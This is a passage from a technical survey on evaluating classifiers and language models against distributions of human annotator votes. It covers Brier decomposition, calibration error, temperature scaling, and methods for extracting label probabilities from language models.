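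| Measure | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on single labels (micro) | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F1 (micro) | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon measure | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Soft F1 extends soft accuracy to items with several labels. It had the highest correlation for RoBERTa, the smaller language model, but was barely ahead of ordinary F1. None of the correlations for LLaMA, the larger model, was statistically significant. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft F1 and the Jensen–Shannon measure, but warn that they tested the measures on only one dataset. They left out cross-entropy and KL divergence because they expected these to correlate highly with measures already in the study, and they did not test the Brier score. The results therefore give no direct evidence that distances match lawyers' preferences better than proper scores do.

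Even a larger study of this kind could not show which measure best identifies accurate probabilities. Suppose 70% of lawyers would label a problem "housing", and one model gives that label a probability of 0.70 while another gives it 1.00. Each lawyer knows their own answer but not how many colleagues would give it. If they each prefer the prediction closer to their own answer, 70% will prefer the second model, although the first is exactly right about lawyers as a group. The study also hid every area of law with a probability of 0.10 or less, so the lawyers could not judge how well a model handled rare answers.

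Expert preferences are better evidence of relevance. For example, a legal charity that wants to send each request to a suitable lawyer would benefit from a measure that predicts which list of legal areas its lawyers find more useful. To test whether a measure rewards accurate probabilities, researchers could use a dataset with many votes per item, such as ChaosNLI, which has 100. They could rank models on random samples of five votes per item and check how often the ranking matches the one from all 100 votes.

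## Separating calibration, resolution and unavoidable disagreement

A high average loss can come from a poor model or from a dataset on which people disagree. Suppose a toxicity dataset has equal numbers of four kinds of comment, and a model gives only two different predictions:

| Share of annotators who say "toxic" | Model's prediction | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
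| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The model's average score is 0.45, barely better than the 0.48 it would get by predicting the overall rate of 0.40 for every comment. A model that predicted every comment's share exactly would still score 0.38, so only 0.07 of the loss is avoidable.

Suppose another model scores 0.40 on a second dataset, where 40% of the comments are toxic and annotators are unanimous about every one. Predicting a 40% probability of toxicity for every comment would again score 0.48, but a perfect model would score 0. The second model has a lower score than the first, even though its avoidable loss is nearly six times as large. Gneiting and Raftery consider average scores directly comparable only when the forecasts cover the same cases.

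### Skill scores

The skill scores described earlier are the usual way to put results from different datasets on one scale:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L}{L_{\text{ref}} - L_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's average loss, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference prediction, usually the average label shares over the whole dataset (the base rates). $L_{\text{best}}$ is the loss of an ideal forecast. Meteorologists normally define the ideal forecast as one that is certain of the actual outcome, so $L_{\text{best}}$ is zero.

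By that definition, the first model has a skill of 6% and the second 17%. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* objects that a perfect score is often unattainable. On the first dataset, no model could have a skill above 21%. If the evaluator sets $L_{\text{best}}$ to 0.38 instead, the first model's skill is 30%, and it ranks ahead of the second.

This repair does not make the skill score proper. In the earlier example with a single comment, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.50 does best by reporting about 0.16. With 10 independent comments of the same kind, the best report is 0.46, and with 100 it is 0.497.

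An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{best}}$ from separate data before collecting the test votes, because dividing by a constant does not change which report is best. An even simpler option is to publish the model's loss, the base rates' loss and an estimate of the unavoidable loss side by side.

### Three parts of the Brier score

The first model's avoidable loss has two causes. It predicts 0.80 for comments that average 0.60 and 0.10 for comments that average 0.20, and it gives the same prediction to comments with different shares. Allan Murphy published a decomposition in 1973 that separates these faults. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives it by comparing three predictions for each item: the model's own prediction $p$, the base rates $b$, and a recalibrated prediction $c$, which is the average annotator distribution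 among all items that received the prediction $p$. If $L(\cdot)$ is the average loss, then

$$L(p) = \bigl[L(p)-L(c)\bigr] - \bigl[L(b)-L(c)\bigr] + L(b),$$

because the added terms cancel. Within a group of items that share a prediction, giving every item the same distribution $r$ has an expected Brier score of

$$\sum_k (r_k-c_k)^2 + \Bigl(1-\sum_k c_k^2\Bigr).$$

The term in large brackets does not depend on $r$, so it cancels in each difference. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $n$ items, the result is

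$$L(p) = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\sum_k (p_{g,k}-c_{g,k})^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\sum_k (c_{g,k}-b_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{1-\sum_k b_k^2}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Calibration error is the gap between what the model predicts for a group and how annotators label that group on average. Resolution, which lowers the loss, is how far the groups' averages differ from the base rates. The first model has a calibration error of 0.05, a resolution of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.48, so its score is 0.05 − 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.45.

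Uncertainty can be split again. If $\pi_{i,k}$ is the share of annotators who would give item $i$ the label $k$, then

$$1-\sum_k b_k^2 = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k(\pi_{i,k}-b_k)^2}_{\text{variation between items}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl(1-\sum_k\pi_{i,k}^2\Bigr)}_{\text{disagreement within items}}.$$

In the example, variation between comments accounts for 0.10 of the uncertainty and disagreement within them for 0.38. A model can explain the first part if its input contains what the annotators responded to, but it cannot explain the second without knowing who will vote. The first model's resolution is 0.08 out of a possible 0.10, so it misses 0.02 of the variation between comments. Its score is the sum of that 0.02, 0.05 for poor calibration and 0.38 for disagreement. Measuring squared distance from the annotator distribution leaves out the 0.38 and reduces the uncertainty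 term to 0.10.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score can be decomposed into the same three parts. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) gives the general formula, which replaces squared distance with the score's own divergence. For log loss, the divergence is KL divergence and the uncertainty term is the entropy of the base rates. Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues (2018), in *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers*, use a related split into calibration and discrimination to assess voice recognition and forensic comparisons of glass.

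The decomposition is useful because calibration error and poor resolution have different remedies. If the first model's developer replaces every 0.80 with 0.60 and every 0.10 with 0.20, the score falls from 0.45 to 0.40. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that no such adjustment can lower the score further, since a function of the predictions alone can remove calibration error but cannot separate items that received the same prediction. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, also note that statistical correction can fix calibration but cannot improve resolution.

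Classifiers seldom give exactly the same prediction twice on real data, so evaluators group similar predictions into bins. Bins with few votes make both calibration error and resolution look too large. If a bin contains ten single votes on evenly split comments, a model that correctly predicts 0.50 will appear to have a calibration error of 0.05 on average. With only one vote per bin, the recalibrated prediction matches every vote and its loss is zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that decomposing a sample's score overstates how much recalibration could improve it.

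### What training on votes improved

Kohli applied the decomposition to three of the ChaosNLI models described in the section on estimating the target, using squared distance from the vote shares:

| Training targets | Calibration error | Resolution | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Smoothed labels (30%) | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| Vote shares | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.079 |

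Smoothing reduced calibration error by 0.021 and raised resolution by only 0.001, as one would expect from a method that treats every item alike. Training on vote shares improved both. Even so, calibration accounts for more than two-thirds of the gain over majority labels. (The parts differ from the total by 0.002 or 0.003, presumably because of binning.)

The uncertainty term, 0.247 for all three models, is the average squared distance between each item's vote shares and the base rates. It measures variation between items, which a model can explain, although Kohli calls it irreducible human disagreement. A model that predicted every item's vote shares exactly would have a resolution of 0.247 and a squared distance of 0 from those shares. The model trained on vote shares explained 69% of this variation and the one trained on majority labels 65%, so both could improve considerably.

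Kohli's claim that resolution measures how well a model sorts items by ambiguity is only partly true. Suppose half of the sentence pairs split 90–10 in favour of entailment over contradiction and the other half split 10–90. A model that separates the two halves has high resolution, even though every pair is equally contested. This explains how the model trained on smoothed labels could have almost as much resolution as the one trained on vote shares but a much lower entropy correlation (0.460 against 0.643).

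### Expected calibration error

Many papers report only a measure of calibration, most often the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts items into $M$ bins by the model's highest probability, called its confidence. In each bin $B_m$, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the accuracy, then averages the gaps over all $n$ items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

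In the first toxicity dataset, the model has a confidence of 0.80 on half of the comments, and its predicted label matches 60% of the votes on them. On the other half, its confidence is 0.90 and its label matches 80% of the votes. Its ECE is therefore 0.15. A model that always predicts the base rate does not distinguish between comments, but its ECE is zero because it has a confidence of 0.60 that each comment is not toxic and that label matches 60% of the votes. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.48 compared with 0.45 for the first model.

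Real classifiers can also have a lower ECE but a worse Brier score. Tao and colleagues compared ways of recalibrating an image network on CIFAR-10H. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.72%, had a Brier score of 0.115, while another, with an ECE of 4.29%, had a better Brier score of 0.112. ECE uses only the top label's probability, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. It is useful as a diagnostic alongside a proper score, but it is a poor basis for ranking models.

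### Calibration against majority labels

Accuracy in ECE usually means agreement with the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes ECE unsuitable for contested items. An oracle that reports the exact vote shares has an accuracy of 1, because its top label always matches the majority, but its confidence is below 1 wherever annotators disagree. On the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.38 for model A, which reports the exact vote shares, and 0.02 for model B, which is overconfident.

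They tested this on the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on single labels. They then applied temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a classifier's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A value above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing the top label. With $T = 2$, RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, which looks close to perfect. But its average distance from the vote shares (half the Manhattan distance) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of both very bad and nearly exact predictions.

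Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data, so these are the best results that temperature scaling could achieve on this measure. For comparison, they also built predictions from 20 of the 100 votes on each item, and these were far closer to the full vote shares than the predictions of either version of RoBERTa. This comparison somewhat favors the human votes, because the 20 were also part of the target.

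Baan and colleagues assume the goal is to predict how individual people label each item, and most projects that collect many votes have this goal. If the goal is instead to predict the majority's choice, majority labels are still the right reference.

The replacement proposed by Baan and colleagues tests whether a prediction matches the vote shares on each item. This is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense, since a model that always predicts the base rates is calibrated but would fail this test. The measure combines calibration and resolution in one number, as a proper score does. However, Baan and colleagues wrongly call their distance a proper scoring rule. The Manhattan distance to a sample of votes can be smaller on average for a distorted prediction than for an honest one.

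### Choosing the temperature from votes

Tao and colleagues show that fitting a temperature to majority labels can make predictions worse. Their artificial dataset has three clusters of points. Annotators are unanimous about the two outer clusters but split 70–30 on the middle one, where the majority label is always the same. They trained a small network on majority labels, then fitted a temperature to additional majority labels. The ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the ECE against annotators' votes rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

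The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. This correction is right if the middle cluster has one correct label, but wrong if 30% of people would choose another label. If the clusters are equally large, a network that was 100% confident in every majority label would have an ECE of 10% against the votes, so scaling produced almost the worst case. Two other standard methods did equally badly.

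The reversal did not recur on real data. The table shows results for an image network (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10H and RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, with ECE measured against annotators' votes:

| Measure | No scaling | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to vote shares | Fitted to one vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H: ECE | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| CIFAR-10H: Brier score | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
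| CIFAR-10H: log loss | 0.692 | 0.363 | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| ChaosNLI: ECE | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| ChaosNLI: Brier score | 0.650 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| ChaosNLI: log loss | 1.384 | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

Both networks were initially so overconfident that the best temperature was well above 1 even for majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, it was 2.03 for majority labels and 3.18 for vote shares.

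Fitting the temperature to vote shares instead of majority labels reduced ECE by about two-thirds on both datasets, but the benefit appears smaller under proper scores. On ChaosNLI, fitting to majority labels had already achieved 87% of the improvement in Brier score and 95% in log loss. The Brier score squares errors, so with two labels, a confidence that is 10 percentage points too high adds only 0.02.

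Using a more flexible correction did not make up for fitting it to majority labels instead of vote shares. Tao and colleagues tested a method that can adjust each label's probability using the probabilities of all the others. On ChaosNLI, fitting it to majority labels gave an ECE of 11.55%, slightly worse than using a single temperature. Fitting it to vote shares gave an ECE of 2.57% and also lowered the Brier score to 0.510.

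These Brier scores do not match the paper's formula, which is the squared distance from the vote shares. Under that formula, always predicting the base rates on ChaosNLI would score about 0.25, the variation between items that Kohli measured on the same dataset. Every model in the ChaosNLI results, including the recalibrated ones, would then be at least twice as bad as that baseline. The values are plausible only as scores against single votes, which also include annotators' disagreement about each item, so the 0.520 is not comparable with Kohli's 0.079.

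One vote per item was enough to choose the temperature. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, the resulting ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE obtained with full vote shares, though only four of those combinations used real votes and the other four used simulated dermatologists. This is expected in theory, because a single vote gives an unbiased estimate of the log loss and the temperature is one parameter fitted to thousands of votes. The vote has to come from a randomly chosen annotator, since a majority label would bring back the original bias.

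### How much recalibration can do without retraining

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of annotators' votes a developer can get from an existing model. The study used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had considered cyberbullying. The model had to predict how annotators rated each comment's severity (mild, moderate or severe). All five gave the same rating to only 4.1% of the comments.

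The researchers began with a model trained on majority labels and improved its probabilities in steps. The scores are squared distances from the vote shares:

| Version of the model | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| 12-parameter correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| 12-parameter correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
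| Retrained on vote shares, then corrected | 0.137 |

The 12-parameter correction is the same kind of flexible adjustment that Tao and colleagues used. Neither it nor temperature scaling normally merges different predictions, so almost all of the fall from 0.294 to 0.144 must come from lower calibration error. Retraining without the correction gave 0.155, which is worse than correcting the original model. A correction with about a thousand parameters reached 0.143, so there was little left to gain from recalibration.

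With only five votes per comment, even a perfect model could not score zero. Bisharat and colleagues estimate the minimum at 0.069 and conclude that the steps from temperature scaling to retraining closed between 50% and 70% of the gap. These percentages are skill scores that treat the attainable minimum, rather than zero, as the best score. Their minimum is probably too low because they calculated it from uncorrected vote shares. The correction given earlier raises it to about 0.086. With that minimum, temperature scaling closes 54% of the gap, the 12-parameter correction fitted to votes closes 72%, and adding retraining brings the total to 75%.

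One vote per comment was again enough to fit the correction, and the score was 0.146 with either one vote or all five. Recalibration did not help to identify contested comments. The entropy of the predictions ranked a contested comment above an uncontested one only 54% of the time, and this stayed close to chance after the correction. Identifying contested comments requires predictions that distinguish them from uncontested ones, which the model's original predictions barely did.

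The results were less favourable on two other datasets. By the paper's percentages, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap on ironic and non-ironic texts but only 27% on abusive messages to chatbots. The 12-parameter correction added nothing on the irony dataset and reduced the figure to 22% on the chatbot messages. Retraining raised the totals to 67% and 32%. The advice in the title is therefore sound for a badly overconfident model, but most of the gap on the chatbot messages remained with or without retraining.

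The irony dataset also records annotators' gender. Men and women had different majority labels on 26% of the items, although they called almost the same proportion ironic. Compared with the corrected original model, retraining on the votes lowered the squared distance from 0.212 to 0.205 for men's votes and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women's, but it did not narrow the difference between the two groups. As in the earlier example of two opposed groups of readers, a model would need each annotator's group as an input to explain such a split.

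## Scoring language models against human label distributions

A proper score requires a probability for every label, but a language model asked to classify a comment normally writes only one label. An evaluator can get probabilities by reading the ones the model computes for its next word, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model for percentages.

How a model's predicted distribution is obtained can matter more than which model is tested. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had models predict how groups such as Republicans or women answer survey questions. It measured error by total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance. GPT-4's average distance from the real answers was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.550 when the distribution came from its next-word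 probabilities. A uniform guess scored 0.363, so GPT-4 was much better than guessing with the first method and much worse with the second.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator lists the labels as options A, B and C, reads the probabilities of the three letters and divides each by their total. Some models give a higher probability to a particular letter or position whatever the question, so *In the Eye of the Beholder* reassigned the letters at random for each item.

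This takes no more computation than asking for the label alone. But *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that some commercial services return no token probabilities and others return only a few. The calculation also ignores any probability on tokens other than the letters. In *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the models tested before any chat training put only about half of their probability on valid answers. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the letter's probability depends on that one piece of reasoning, which usually already contains an answer.

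Token probabilities from chat models are typically too concentrated. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three open models with responses to the World Values Survey. The average entropy was 0.77 for the human answers and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the models' token probabilities. Meister and colleagues saw similar errors in token probabilities for a biased coin, even though the prompt gave the coin's chance of heads. Fitting a temperature lowered GPT-4's distance on the survey questions from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

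### Counting repeated answers

Sampling works with any service. The evaluator asks the same question $n$ times with randomness on and uses the share of answers that name each label as the model's probability for that label. Four samples cost four times as much as one, and long reasoning makes each more expensive. At a temperature of 1, the shares estimate the same distribution as the token probabilities, so they are just as concentrated and also noisy. A lower temperature concentrates them further, so that at 0.7 a 70–30 split becomes 77–23.

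Suppose a model labels the sentence pair with votes of 62, 25 and 13 ten times and answers "entailment" every time. The raw shares are 1, 0 and 0, so the log loss is infinite. Yet ten identical answers do not show that the other labels have zero probability, because a model that gives entailment 0.90 will produce them 35% of the time. A common repair adds a small number $\alpha$ to each of the $K$ labels' counts:

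$$p_k = \frac{n_k+\alpha}{n+K\alpha}.$$

The score then depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Entailment | Each other label | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.760 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.758 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.010 | 1.77 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.043 | 1.25 | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0.846 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 0.620 |

A uniform guess has a log loss of 1.10 and a Brier score of 0.667. The same ten answers therefore score better than a uniform guess when $\alpha$ is 1 and worse at every smaller value in the table. The score also depends on the number of labels. With 28 emotion labels and $\alpha = 1$, ten identical answers give the chosen label a probability of only 0.29, so a model that is right every time on a unanimous item has a log loss of 1.24. Because the score partly measures the extraction method, an evaluator should choose $\alpha$ on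 separate data and use the same $\alpha$ and $n$ for every model.

The Brier score stays finite without smoothing, but sampling biases it. If $q$ is the model's true answer distribution and $\hat{q}$ the shares in $n$ samples, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(\hat{q},\pi)\bigr] = S(q,\pi) + \frac{1-\sum_k q_k^2}{n}.$$

Drawing too few samples from a model inflates its score most when its probabilities are spread out, whereas having too few annotators inflates every model's squared distance equally. With one sample per item, the exact model A has an expected Brier score of 1.07 on this pair, and the overconfident model B has 0.78. B still has the lower expected score with two samples, but A has the lower one with three. With at least two samples, the evaluator can remove the bias by subtracting $(1-\sum_k \hat{q}_k^2)/(n-1)$ from each item's score. Log loss has no exact correction, for the same reason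 that entropy has none.

### Probabilities stated in words

The evaluator can also ask the model to state, in a fixed format, what percentage of annotators would choose each label. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that a stated confidence costs 1.7 times as much as a bare label. Models tend to give round numbers. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. If a model states 0% for a label that some annotators chose, the log loss is again infinite.

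In Liu and colleagues' study, the distributions that models stated were slightly too flat, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87. Flatness can make a model look well informed. OLMo is an open model whose training data contained almost no Mongolian text, yet its stated distributions matched Mongolia's survey answers second best among 66 countries and regions. Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform, so a flat distribution matches them closely. Publishing the score of a uniform guess for each country would expose such cases.

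Even so, stated percentages usually match human answers best. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers to one survey was 0.011–0.023 when models gave a distribution and 0.056–0.090 when they gave a single answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated probabilities with the shares in ten samples across 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. On randomly chosen items, the stated probabilities were closer to the human votes in 92.5% of combinations, although the samples were usually better at identifying the majority label. However, the test put sampling at a disadvantage because the prompt asked for the most likely human label, and a perfect model would give the same answer all ten times. Asking the model to answer as a randomly chosen annotator would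 have been fairer.

A model's stated percentages may also not match its behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the most probable answer differed between the stated and token distributions on 37% of the World Values Survey questions. They propose mixing the two distributions. Across six models and three survey datasets, the mixture raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but its distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. It is simpler to score whichever distribution people will use. If a website displays the stated percentages, those are the relevant forecast. If researchers use a model's individual answers in place of human survey responses, they should score the share of sampled answers that falls on each option.

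### How close models come on contested items

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested models that accept video on 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. The study ran each model five times and compared its average answer with the annotators' vote shares. Annotators often disagreed about whether a post was intolerant, and on this question medium-sized models had the best Brier scores. Gemma 3 scored 0.17 with 12 billion parameters and 0.31 with 27 billion, while Qwen 2.5 VL scored 0.12 with 7 billion and 0.20 with 72 billion. On two contested questions about entertainment, the largest Qwen model did best.

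These scores appear to square the error in only one of the two probabilities. If so, a model that always reported 0.50 could never score worse than 0.25, yet 10 of the 18 scores on contested questions were worse. Using only five runs accounts for at most 0.05 of any score.

Image classifiers output probabilities directly, but those probabilities do not track human disagreement closely either. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight classifiers on single labels and tested them on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of faces with up to ten votes each on the emotion shown. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. All eight models chose the same label on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images even though the annotators were divided.

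The 50.4% figure overstates the problem, because each CIFAR-10H image has about 51 human votes but only eight model predictions. If every voter had a 1% chance of a stray click, 40% of unambiguous images would have at least one dissenting vote among 51, but only 8% would have one among eight. The correlations are better evidence, since one stray vote barely changes the entropy.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* compares text with pictures by having five people from a pool of 21 annotators judge each of 225 statements, first against a written caption and then against the photograph it described. The researchers took token probabilities from 13 vision-language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The lowest total variation distance from the votes was 0.185 for captions and 0.388 for photographs, and the best accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.8%. Human disagreement did not clearly increase, so it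 cannot explain the drop. Most captions had a neutral majority label, which made them easier, but every model also did worse on photographs among pairs whose photograph had a neutral majority. The models' entropy was only weakly related to human uncertainty, measured both by the entropy of the votes and by how unsure the annotators said they were. The median correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs.

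Results for emotion labels are similar. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers per model for each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and the human votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.558 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.587 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.453 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the dataset, scored 0.299. With only three to five votes per comment, even a perfect model would have a divergence well above zero, and RoBERTa benefited from being scored on smooth probabilities instead of counts. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 helped a little, lowering Claude Haiku's divergence from 0.624 to 0.576.

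Varying the prompt may be a better way to find contested items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), several open models labeled texts less consistently across prompts when human coders had disagreed about them, though Mistral labeled those texts more consistently.

Research on this question lags behind model releases. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 paper includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash but none of the strongest models of that month. Stronger models may well do better, but size alone has not reliably predicted performance. In Ni and colleagues' tests of models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, performance improved with size more consistently for predicting majority labels than for matching the votes on contested items.

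### Averaging predictions and picking the best one

Asking for a distribution several times and averaging the replies is a cheap improvement. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected ten stated distributions per item from Qwen3-32B, as they describe in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*. They compared averaging with best-of-N selection, in which another model grades the reasoning behind each reply and keeps the prediction with the highest grade. The table shows distances from the votes (Wasserstein for the first two datasets, Manhattan for the others):

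| Dataset | One prediction | Average of ten | Best-of-N | Closest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Irony | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| VariErr | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Averaging helped on all four datasets, while selection barely helped. The last column shows how well a perfect selector could do, although some of its advantage comes from matching a few votes by luck.

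Although the competition used distances, there is a simple reason to expect averaging to help under a proper score as well. For squared distance, if $\bar{p}$ is the average of $N$ predictions $p_i$, then

$$\|\bar{p}-\pi\|^2 = \frac1N\sum_i\|p_i-\pi\|^2 - \frac1N\sum_i\|p_i-\bar{p}\|^2.$$

The average therefore beats a typical single prediction by exactly the amount the predictions vary. Under log loss, the average prediction's loss also cannot exceed the average of the individual losses. Selecting one prediction offers no such guarantee, because the result depends on the grader. A false step in mathematics usually ruins the answer, but a reply can reason sensibly about how people might read a joke and still get the percentages wrong.

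Averaging a model's replies cannot remove an error they all share. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that repeated runs on a security survey gave nearly identical distributions, so their difference from the human answers was systematic.

### Why chat training concentrates probability

Before chat training, a language model learns to predict text by minimising log loss. Many people wrote that text, so the model minimises its loss by reproducing the variety in what they wrote. Later training often rewards the model for good answers instead. If the reward is 1 when the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen annotator and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is one minus the expected loss under the improper linear score, and always giving the most common answer maximises it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original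 model, which limits this effect but does not reverse it.

Sorensen and colleagues measured the effect of instruction tuning (training to follow instructions in a chat) on three model families. One test gave each model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict that person's next answer. Gemma's log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 after tuning, while its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. In 20 of 21 comparisons on other tasks, the tuned model's distribution was further from the target. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning creates strong priors that examples in the prompt cannot easily override, or that tuning relies too much on tasks with one right answer.

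### Prompting and fine-tuning as remedies

Adding examples to the prompt has mixed effects. In tests by Ni and colleagues, including five examples usually helped models on hate speech, but for preferences between chatbot replies, the examples moved predictions further from the human votes in every comparison. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also found no consistent benefit.

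Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second in the competition. They showed each model up to ten of an annotator's past labels, had it predict that annotator's next label, and combined the predictions for all the annotators into a distribution over labels. The models imitated individual habits well, such as one annotator's tendency to give a rating of 0. But they often predicted unanimity on items that looked simple but had divided annotators. In one such item, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic.

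In Ni and colleagues' study, prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary chat models, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse on contested items. In a small sample, the reasoning models' replies mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. None of these prompts worked well on contested items, where the minority share was always between one third and one half. A constant prediction of 0.50 would be off by at most 0.167 on these items, but the prompted models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.29 across model sizes.

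Training on the votes has a larger effect. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state percentages for ChaosNLI and rewarded it in different ways:

| Reward | Jensen–Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Match to majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Match to vote shares | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Match to vote shares, more weight on contested items | 0.181 | 76.8% |

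Rewarding the majority label improved accuracy but moved the predicted percentages further from the votes, while rewarding the whole distribution improved accuracy and moved them closer. The benefit of the extra weight is harder to explain, because the training method standardises rewards among replies to the same item, which should cancel any weight those replies share. The comparison favours training on vote shares, since the reward was based on the same distance that the table reports. A proper score would be just as practical as a reward, and safer for datasets with few votes.

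Fine-tuning can also restore the spread that chat training removes. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on a large set of tasks with varied human answers or random draws. After this training, Gemma's log loss on the World Values Survey test, which was not among those tasks, was 1.36, below its level before chat training. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that models trained to match human distributions also matched them on new questions in the same domain, but could lose other abilities, such as creativity.

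### Free-text answers

Everything so far assumes a closed list of labels. Suppose annotators instead describe the emotion in a comment in their own words, and one writes "irritated". One model gives "annoyed" a probability of 0.5, "irritated" 0.3 and "happy" 0.2. Another gives "irritated" and "happy" 0.5 each. Scored on the exact words, the first model has a log loss of 1.20 and the second 0.69. If "annoyed" and "irritated" count as the same answer, the first model's loss falls to 0.22 and the second's stays at 0.69.

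Log loss adds up over stages, which shows where the difference comes from:

$$-\log p(\text{wording}) = -\log p(\text{meaning}) - \log p(\text{wording}\mid\text{meaning}).$$

Of the first model's loss, 0.22 comes from the meaning and 0.98 from the choice of word. Log loss on exact strings is still strictly proper, but it rewards predicting how people phrase things, which the evaluator may not care about. The problem grows with length because every token adds to the loss. On long written opinions, Sorensen and colleagues report an average log loss of 928 for Gemma before instruction tuning and 1,070 after it. Much of that difference could come from writing style, so their multiple-choice results are better evidence that tuning distorts opinions.

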